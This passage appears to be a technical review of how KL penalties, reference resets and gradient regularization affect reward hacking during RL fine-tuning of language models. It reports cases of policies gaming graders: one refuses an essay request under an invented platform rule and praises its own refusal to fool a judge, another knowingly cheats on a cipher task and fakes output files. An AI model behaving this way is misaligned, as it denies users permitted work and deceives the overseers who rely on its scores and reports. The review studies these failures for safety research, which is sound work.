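When trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, the Llama policy learned to fool the gold judge as well, so the gold score now rose together with the training score. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits, the policy refused and cited an invented platform rule against writing essays. It then printed a line marking the end of the response and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this output a 9. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected.

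The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies found effective exploits late. These runs had no KL penalty, and Liu and colleagues tested the penalty only with a non-reasoning judge, so nobody knows whether it would have blocked this exploit. The case also shows that the gold-model design produces wrong results once a policy learns to fool the gold model.

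### Where the penalty prevented a collapse

The best evidence for the penalty comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In one setup, a rule checked the final answer. In the other, a small judge model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. In both setups, a response could earn up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for formatting.

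The table gives the true accuracy on test problems, in percent:

| Policy and reward | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5B, rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without regularization, the 1.5B policy lost nearly all its accuracy when trained against the judge, falling by 36 points. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, accuracy rose by 18 points during training, but still ended about 17 points below the result with the rule-based reward.

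The smaller policy benefited much less. Its gain of 3.5 points under the judge is less than the standard deviation of the unregularized runs, which was 3.8 points across three seeds. Without regularization, this policy exploited the judge with excess brackets and new HTML tags, and the penalty limited such hacking. But the penalty also lowered this policy's score by 8 points under the rule-based reward, where there was no judge to exploit. Slower learning may therefore have cancelled much of the benefit.

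The penalty probably caused that 8-point loss by slowing the approach to the optimum. The optimum of the penalised objective doesn't explain the loss, because at $\beta = 0.05$ a reward of 2 for correctness multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{40}$, which is enough to overcome almost any low starting rate.

Gradient regularization works differently. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward gradient from the objective:

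$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

Here $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The code computes the gradient, shifts the weights a small distance along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients gives a direction toward a region where the reward changes more gently. The idea is that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to a response changes the proxy reward a lot but is unlikely to change the true reward as much. In the judge experiments, the gradient grew as hacking began.

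The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, so it doesn't directly apply to text. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour an exploit that lies on a flat peak. This could matter on a saturated plateau because, if every sample exploits the judge and earns the same reward, the task gradient is already zero and gradient regularization has nothing to reduce.

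The comparison between gradient regularization and the KL penalty is not quite even. The GSM8K runs used untuned strengths for both methods but a different learning rate for each. The researchers tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and for the unregularized runs, and kept the higher one for gradient regularization, but they report no such trial for the KL penalty. Only the 0.5B results are averaged over several seeds.

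A second experiment from the same paper bears on the comparison with early stopping. The researchers trained policies on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano. They tuned $\beta$ and stopped every run early on the basis of its win rate. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the final responses with reference responses:

| Policy | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
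|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The unregularized runs did worse than those with a KL penalty at all three sizes, even though they also stopped early. This suggests that the penalty does more than stop a run early. One possible reason is that these runs made a single update per batch, so PPO's limit on drift from a recent policy had no effect and the KL penalty mattered more. The penalized runs may also have benefited from tuning, which allowed several attempts. Results varied widely with the starting policy and reward model. Three repetitions of the 1.5B pipeline with a KL penalty gave win rates of 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%.

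A strong penalty can also stop hacking by preventing most learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a policy could earn full reward with a vacuous definition instead of a correct solution. Without regularization, it hacked in 49.8% of cases under one type of prompt. A heavier KL penalty suppressed this, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt type. The paper's alternative, PPR, also uses a KL penalty, but aims it at outputs that the initial model's default persona rarely produces. PPR suppressed hacking and kept the accuracy gain.

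The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in June 2026 that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to reward hack, and that their written reasoning reflected the hacking less.

### When the reward is correct and quality still falls

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty on a related failure. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO on mathematics problems. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at about step 140 and then fell. They resumed training from the checkpoint just before the decline, adding a KL penalty with that checkpoint as the reference, so the penalty pulled the policy toward the best version found so far.

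Without a penalty, accuracy began to fall immediately. With $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy improved briefly and then fell. Only $\beta = 1$ prevented the decline, but it also prevented further progress. That value is 25 times DeepSeekMath's coefficient and 1,000 times DeepSeek-R1's. Using the original base model as the reference made accuracy fall rapidly.

Most of these runs used the $k_3$ estimator in the loss, which has a biased gradient. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the sweep with another estimator:

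$$k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)^2$$

Its gradient is the log-ratio times $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which averages to the true KL gradient. The results followed the same pattern, so the bias of $k_3$ doesn't explain the failure.

The policy learned patterns that solved the training problems but did not carry over to new ones, which is closer to overfitting by Lambert's distinction. The verifier applied the same standard in training and validation, and Huang and colleagues distinguish the problem from reward hacking caused by a flawed proxy. The result is therefore not evidence that the penalty fails to stop exploits. The reward also had not reached a plateau.

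Ackermann and colleagues found something similar on MATH with a rule-based reward. Between steps 250 and 1,000, an unregularized policy's accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3%, while its accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. They call the unregularized policy's pattern a form of reward hacking, although the extra correct answers were genuine. They did not test a KL penalty on this task.

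### Forward and reverse KL

Huang and colleagues measured the KL divergence in both directions to find out why the penalty failed. They call the usual penalty, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reverse KL. The forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, swaps the arguments, so it is large when the policy has stopped producing something that the reference often produces.

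Suppose the reference solves a problem by two correct methods, each half of the time, and the policy gradually abandons the second:

| Policy's use of the second method | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.0001% | 0.69 | 6.21 |

The reverse KL never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, even if the second method disappears. With ten equally common methods, keeping only one produces a reverse KL of $\ln 10$, or 2.3. The penalty is then 0.23 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.3 at $\beta = 1$, compared with standardised advantages of around 1. This may partly explain why only the largest coefficient held the policy in place.

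After 100 steps of resumed training, a higher $\beta$ had sharply reduced the reverse KL but had reduced the forward KL much less. Huang and colleagues conclude that the policy had narrowed to a few "shortcut" patterns already present in the reference and had lost other methods that generalise better. A large forward KL shows that the policy dropped some of the reference's responses, but it doesn't prove that this caused the fall in accuracy.

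On average, $k_3$ in the loss has the forward KL's gradient. But the large corrections come only from responses that the policy hardly ever samples, as in the abstention example, which probably explains the result.

The forward KL penalizes rare exploits less than the reverse KL does. If a policy switches half of its responses to an exploit that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, the forward KL is 0.69 nats, compared with 6.2 for the reverse KL.

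### Why the results differ

The same nominal $\beta$ can protect against reward hacking to very different degrees, depending on how rewards are scaled. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that does not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. If their judge's scores convert linearly to reward, one point is worth 0.5. At $\beta = 0.05$, an exploit that gains one point overtakes the honest answer only if it is less than $e^{0.5/0.05}$, or about 22,000, times rarer under the reference policy. In code that does standardise, the reward gap between honest answers and exploits is at least 2 in a group containing only those two kinds of response. At the same $\beta$, the exploit can overtake even if it is up to $e^{40}$, or about $10^{17}$, times rarer. Both figures assume the correct KL gradient, so they are only a rough guide to these runs. They could still explain why $\beta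 = 0.05$ helped with one judge and not with another.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), which trained small models under many variations of one recipe, provides some direct evidence that standardising offsets the penalty. The paper measured how many successful groups a run needed. Runs with both a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ and division by the standard deviation needed about as many as runs with neither.

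Whether a KL penalty stops an exploit depends as much on the exploit's reward advantage and its rarity under the reference model as on $\beta$. A penalty should restrain stray brackets and invented tags, which are improbable under almost any reference model, more easily than fluent flattery, which the reference model already produces occasionally. None of these studies measured how likely its exploits were under the reference model, so their coefficients are hard to compare.

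Whether the penalty helps also depends on the quality of the reference. Li and colleagues found with their multiplication problems that the penalty helps only if training would otherwise reach something worse than the reference. The GSM8K results roughly fit this pattern. The penalty helped a great deal when the 1.5B reference was 37.5% accurate and unregularized training against the judge reached only 1.9%. It did harm with the 0.5B reference, which was 3.0% accurate, compared with 52.1% after training with the rule. Ackermann and colleagues also improved several results by resetting the reference during training.

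Short runs can make a delay look like prevention. In the idealised example with a one-in-a-million exploit, $\beta = 0.003$ postpones the takeover from step 4,900 to step 8,800. If training stopped at step 6,000, the penalty would appear to have prevented it. The AlpacaFarm runs lasted at most 1,000 gradient steps. Huang and colleagues observed a similar delay only because they kept training after accuracy first improved, although their policy was not exploiting a flawed reward.

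### Starting from a policy that already hacks

Preventing an exploit is easier than reversing one. At the start of a run, the policy still produces honest answers, so the penalty only has to offset the exploit's reward advantage. Once the exploit dominates the policy's outputs, training also has to restore honest answers that the policy may no longer sample.

Nearly all of the experiments above test whether the KL penalty prevents reward hacking, not whether it reverses it. Gao, Liu, Ackermann and their colleagues applied the penalty from the start of RL. The tiny transformer that Li and colleagues used was already hacking before RL, but its reference model was too.

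Huang and colleagues come closer to testing reversal. They resumed one run from step 200, after accuracy had fallen, but replaced the KL penalty with a different method. Of the 16 responses in each group, 15 came from the current policy, and the last was an "anchor", a response from the reference that the verifier had marked correct. They also changed the objective to optimise a mixture of the policy and the reference. The degraded policy clearly recovered, but not to the level of a run that started from the peak checkpoint. When training started from the peak, the method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.1% to 43.0% in 200 further steps.

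Anchors address the sampling problem directly because the policy can learn from a good response it did not produce in that batch. However, if the verifier accepts exploits, an anchor can be an exploit too. For a policy that already hacks, developers would therefore have to take anchors from an earlier checkpoint that mostly did not hack, and they would need to know which checkpoint that was.

*IR$^3$* (2026) does set out to repair a policy that already hacks, but it changes the reward. The method first estimates the reward that the policy appears to be pursuing and separates it into a clean part and a hacking part. Its simplest repair then trains on the clean part alone:

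$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r_{\text{clean}}(y)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the policy in need of repair. The penalty pulls toward the hacking policy here, so that the repair changes as little else as possible. If that policy exploits nine times as often as it answers honestly and $\beta = 0.1$, the clean reward has to favour the honest answer by $0.1\ln 9$, or 0.22, just to make the two equally likely. Reducing the exploit to one response per 1,000 honest ones takes a gap of 0.91. The changed reward therefore has to reverse the exploit against the pull of the KL penalty. Other versions subtract the hacking part from the reward, raise a penalty on it automatically for as long as hacking exceeds a set limit, or use distillation that filters out responses relying on the hacking features.

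None of these studies takes a policy that already exploits its reward and strengthens the penalty toward an honest reference while leaving the reward unchanged. A direct test would resume training from one hacking checkpoint at several values of $\beta$ and compare the results with runs that repair the reward or add honest anchors. It would need long runs, since even the idealised update took 3,700 steps to bring the exploit below a majority after a tenfold increase in $\beta$.

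## Moving, weakening or removing the reference

Most of the experiments so far kept the reference policy and $\beta$ fixed for the whole run. Developers can also adjust $\beta$ during training, replace the reference with a newer copy of the policy, or drop the penalty. All three changes affect which policy training converges to, and developers often make two of them because the reward has stopped rising.

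### A coefficient that follows a target

The first project to apply RL from human feedback to language models, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues in 2019, chose a target for the KL instead of a value for $\beta$. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives the rule that adjusted $\beta$ after each update:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

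$\beta$ grows when the KL is above the target, which pulls the policy back, and shrinks when the KL is below it. Clipping limits each change in $\beta$ to 2%. Runs with different random seeds end up at about the same KL, which makes them easier to compare.

The rule does not depend on the reward, so on a plateau where the KL is 20% or more below the target, $\beta$ keeps falling by 2% per update and halves every 35 updates. It stops falling only when the policy has moved far enough from the reference for the KL to reach the target.

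Whether this is dangerous depends on how much KL the honest solution requires. In the earlier example, the reference gives the honest answer 20% of the time, so always answering honestly takes 1.6 nats. With a target of 1.5 nats, the controller settles at $\beta \approx 0.18$, and the optimal policy produces one exploit for every 150,000 honest answers. Honest answers alone can't reach a target of 5 nats, so the controller settles at $\beta \approx 0.0043$, where a third of the responses are exploits. A real policy could also use up the extra KL in other ways, such as always choosing the same wording, but the controller does nothing to make these more likely than exploits.

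The controller may also react too late. Under the idealised update with a step size of 0.05, the KL stays near 1.6 nats for thousands of steps while the exploit is still rare. The KL reaches the 5-nat target at about step 4,600. By then $\beta$ has fallen below $10^{-40}$, unless the code sets a minimum, and $\beta$ needs about 4,600 more updates to recover, during which the exploit takes over.

A fixed target also doesn't prevent the problem Kwa and colleagues described, where a policy can make its exploits more extreme without raising the KL. Lambert notes that developers have since returned to a small constant $\beta$ or, in many recipes for training reasoning models, removed the penalty.

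### Resetting the reference when progress stops

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy under training, so the KL and the penalty's pull both drop to about zero. NVIDIA's ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning) introduced resets to reasoning models. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reasoning behind ProRL is that with a fixed reference, the accumulated KL eventually dominates the objective and training stalls after a few hundred steps.

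*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how an NVIDIA team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The team used $\beta = 0.0001$ and the $k_3$ estimator in the loss. When validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, they reset the reference and cleared the optimizer's stored averages.

It is not obvious how such a small penalty could dominate, since even a KL of 100 nats would reduce the reward by only 0.01 points. The KL term may have dominated the logged loss but not the gradient. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so the task term's logged value can be close to zero even when its gradient is large. Alternatively, a few tokens may have produced very large corrections. The $k_3$ loss pushes on a sampled token with strength $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1)$. If the reference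 makes that token 10,000 times as likely as the policy does, the push is about 1, as large as a typical standardised advantage.

The clearest evidence for the resets comes from the first two of the project's eight stages, because later stages also changed the data, the reward, the number of samples or the permitted response length. Training became unstable at the end of the first stage, and extending it caused a sharp drop on Codeforces programming problems. After a reset, training with the same settings produced further improvement. The team cleared the optimizer at the same time, so the new reference may not account for all of that improvement.

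In the third stage, the model began repeating its answers and not ending its responses. The team addressed this through the reward rather than the reference, by adding a penalty for responses that did not terminate correctly.

### What repeated resets do to the optimum

Suppose each round of training continues until the policy reaches the optimum for coefficient $\beta$, and the next round uses that optimum as its reference. The first round gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The second gives

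$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

and after $i$ rounds

$$\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{i r/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\beta/i)}$$

Ackermann and colleagues derive that the policy after $i$ rounds of updating the reference is the one that a single run would reach with the original reference and a coefficient of $\beta/i$. The overall regularization therefore weakens with each round, even though each round may look well regularized on its own.

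With the one-in-a-million exploit that scores 1.05 against the honest answer's 1, each round at $\beta = 0.01$ multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^5$, or 148:

| Round | Equivalent $\beta$ | Exploit's share | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.07% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 9.9% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.0033 | 94% | 2.0 | 12.9 |

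In the third round, the equivalent coefficient falls below 0.0041, the threshold at which this exploit overtakes the honest answer. A developer who logs only the KL from the latest reference would never see it exceed 2 nats, so the KL from the original model is worth logging too.

Shorter rounds don't prevent this. At $\beta = 0.01$, a round of 200 idealised steps ends long before the penalty has much effect. Resetting the reference after every such round lets the exploit overtake at about step 5,100, compared with 4,900 without a penalty. With a fixed reference, the exploit never overtakes.

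Resets are less harmful if the exploit scores no higher than the honest answer. Each round then multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the honest answer by at most 1, so an exploit that was relatively rare on that prompt under the original reference stays relatively rare.

The result also shows that if developers reset the reference after the policy has learned an exploit, the KL penalty can preserve that exploit. After the third round, the exploit is 16 times as common as the honest answer. If this policy becomes the reference, no value of $\beta$ can bring the exploit's odds below 16 to 1 while its reward stays higher. If the developers then repair the reward so that both responses score 1, the optimum under the new reference keeps the odds at 16 to 1, whereas the original reference would return them to 1 to 200,000.

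A plateau is therefore a risky trigger for a reset, because an exploit can spread while the average reward hardly changes. Huang and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem in their mathematics runs by taking the reference from just before validation accuracy fell. That requires a quality measure the policy has not learned to exploit, because a validation score from the same verifier would count the exploits as successes.

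### Resets that improved the true reward

Ackermann and colleagues found that resets reduced reward hacking on a summarization task, although the calculation suggests they should make it worse. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. They then trained policies with GRPO, resetting the reference every 200 steps whether or not the reward had flattened.

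The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to a reference summary written by a person:

| Policy | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, resets also achieved higher gold scores than every fixed $\beta$ in a comparison at different distances from the initial model. The fixed-reference runs used coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08, while the runs with resets used 0.2 to 0.4.

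At the start of each round, the gradient spiked and the proxy reward rose quickly. The gradient shrank only after the reward had stopped rising. The reward model's errors in predicting the gold model's preferences on the policy's own responses fell too, and random changes to the policy's weights lowered the proxy reward less than before. In these runs, training after the reward flattened made the proxy more reliable on the policy's current responses. Longer rounds generally gave better results, but the team judged that rounds of 400 steps took too much compute.

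Their explanation is that stochastic gradient descent tends to drift toward flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the reward. A reset then makes the policy found there the new reference, so the next round starts where the reward model is more accurate. They connect flatness to accuracy by considering pairs of similar responses with very different proxy scores. If the true reward changes smoothly, such a gap has to be partly an error. The loss that the proxy suffers beyond that of a perfect reward model is at least

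$$2\,\big[\sigma(a) - \sigma(b)\big]^2\,P$$

where $P$ is the probability that two sampled responses form such a pair, $a$ is the smallest proxy gap that counts, and $b < a$ is the largest possible true gap. If $a = 2$, $b = 0.5$ and 10% of sampled pairs qualify, the extra loss is at least 0.013.

The bound shows that sharp differences imply errors, but it does not show that flat regions are free of errors. The proof also has the limits already noted for gradient regularization. For text, it is unclear how to measure the distance between two responses. The true reward may also not be smooth, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

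The advantage of resets did not hold reliably on another task, the AlpacaFarm instructions. Win rates for the three policy sizes were 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed KL penalty. Early stopping may have cut short the phase after the reward flattened, when resets are supposed to help.

### Why the theory and the experiment can both hold

The $\beta/i$ result describes a policy's final distribution, which determines both the true reward and the proxy reward. If a run with resets and a run with a smaller fixed $\beta$ reached the same optimum, their gold scores would be identical. Ackermann and colleagues compared $\beta = 0.3$ with resets against $\beta = 0.06$ without them. At about the point where the theory predicts equal proxy rewards, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold score was much higher with resets. At least one of the two policies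 was therefore not at the theoretical optimum, and the gold score depends on which of the many policies with the same proxy reward a run reaches.

They also tested whether lowering the coefficient was enough. They kept the original reference and used $\beta/i$ in round $i$, so that the optimum would be the same as with resets. This did better than a constant $\beta$ but not as well as resets. They attribute the advantage of resets to the newer reference, which keeps the policy close to the good region found in the previous round.

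The comparison doesn't rule out another explanation. Their code put the standard KL estimator in the loss, where on average it penalises the swapped KL, whose optimum has a different formula. Repeated resets then no longer reduce to $\beta/i$, so the schedule and the resets may have had different optima from the start.

The experiments also stopped well before the theory predicts trouble from a rare exploit. In the test of different reset intervals, each run lasted 1,500 steps, or seven full rounds at the usual interval of 200. Starting from $\beta = 0.3$, seven rounds lower the equivalent coefficient only to 0.043. In the toy example, this raises the exploit's odds from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 62,000, and the exploit would need more than 70 rounds to overtake. The reward scales differ, so these figures don't transfer directly, but they show how resets can improve a short run with a large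 $\beta$ and still favour an exploit if the resets continue.

### Training agents without a reference penalty

Many recent recipes omit the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese open-weight model, says the developers removed it from the reasoning stage to speed up improvement. Lambert reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses neither the penalty nor a reference policy. He says the same of its predecessor, K2, but Ackermann and colleagues list K2 among the models that kept the penalty.

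Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, also set $\beta$ to zero when they trained open models to complete tasks in a computer terminal. Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. This doesn't show whether the penalty would have reduced exploits, because the training reward falls in a collapse but can stay high when a policy exploits its verifier.

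Agent developers now worry more about drift from the sampling policy than about drift from the original model. Large runs use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token, because of numerical differences or because the sampling program has older weights. These mismatches accumulate over long tasks. Lambert reports that in TMAX, instability increased once a task took more than 10 model turns and was absent below 5. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), on training a trillion-parameter model, found that the gap between the two programs and the size of the gradient both grew rapidly under ordinary GRPO.

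GLM-5 uses a filter called IcePop to limit this mismatch. For each token, the filter divides the training program's probability by the sampling program's, both computed from the weights that generated the response. The token contributes to the update only if the ratio is between 0.5 and 2. If the training program assigns a probability of 0.30 and the sampling program assigns 0.10, the ratio is 3, so the filter drops the token.

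TMAX uses DPPO, which compares the two probabilities by their difference instead of their ratio because ratios for rare tokens are noisy. It drops a token if the difference exceeds 0.1. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 passes this test despite a tenfold change, while one that rises from 0.50 to 0.65 fails. The test therefore places little restriction on an exploit that begins with a rare token.

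These limits restrict how far the policy moves between sampling and updating. None of them compares the policy with the model as it was before RL, and the sampling policy keeps moving. If a limit lets a token's probability grow by at most 28% per batch, a one-in-a-million token could still reach 50% after 54 batches.

TMAX also shows how much a run without a reference penalty depends on its verifiers. A language-model judge rated the verifiers too weak in 76% of the original 14,601 training tasks. In another 11%, the answer or the tests were already in the environment. Ivison and colleagues repaired most of the faulty tasks and removed the rest. Training on the new set raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on a terminal benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%, probably because the model could rely less on shortcuts.

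Even after the repairs, a light check of the trained model's benchmark runs found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the model was supposed to recover a cipher's key by analysis but imported it from the program's internal data. It described this as cheating in its reasoning and submitted the answer anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it had to process, then created placeholder files and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero.

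### Recipes that still keep a penalty

Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models that have to change a lot during RL. Their model could already reason step by step before RL. Without a KL penalty or another countermeasure, its entropy fell sharply early in training. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 reduced the fall, and they combined it with DAPO's looser upper clipping limit.

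*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) keeps a KL term but swaps its arguments and reweights the reference according to reward. These changes are meant to let the policy find good solutions that the original model rarely produces. But the swapped KL also penalizes a rare exploit very little, as the earlier comparison of the two directions showed, so the change could make both good solutions and exploits easier to reach.

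Some work from 2026 also keeps the penalty. Yao and colleagues' FRPO centers on a corrected KL penalty, and Lambert notes that Open Instruct, the training code that TMAX extends, has a constant $\beta$ of 0.05 in its loss. TMAX sets $\beta$ to zero instead.

*RAGEN-2* gives a reason to be cautious about regularization on a plateau. It studies agents whose responses become boilerplate that hardly depends on the prompt, even though their entropy looks stable. It proposes that this happens because rewards for responses to the same prompt vary too little, so the regularizers dominate the update and erase differences between responses to different prompts. An entropy bonus seems more likely to do this than a KL penalty, because a reference model's responses do depend on the prompt.

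### What still moves an unpenalised policy

Like DAPO, TMAX discards groups of attempts that all earn the same reward, so its updates come only from prompts with mixed results, which can become a small minority on a plateau. When Ivison and colleagues trained on an easier set of terminal tasks, each step eventually needed seven times as many attempts as the batch could use.

The updates from these prompts need not be small. TMAX refills each batch with mixed groups. Its optimizer, AdamW, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so the weights can keep moving at a similar speed even if the gradients shrink.

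Suppose 31 of 32 attempts at a hard task fail and one passes by exploiting the verifier. TMAX subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so with pass-or-fail rewards the exploit gets an advantage of +0.97 and each failure gets −0.03. A reference penalty could have offset part of the exploit's advantage. Without one, only a verifier that rejects the exploit, or legitimate successes on later attempts, can stop training from reinforcing it.

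Training on the policy's own samples somewhat limits its drift from the original model. Lambert cites research by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that among policies that solve a new task, RL tends to reach those with a small KL from the original model. This could explain why many runs without a KL penalty remain coherent. This tendency offers less protection against exploits, because some of them also need only a small KL. On a task that the policy can't solve, the nearest policy with a high reward may be one that exploits the verifier.
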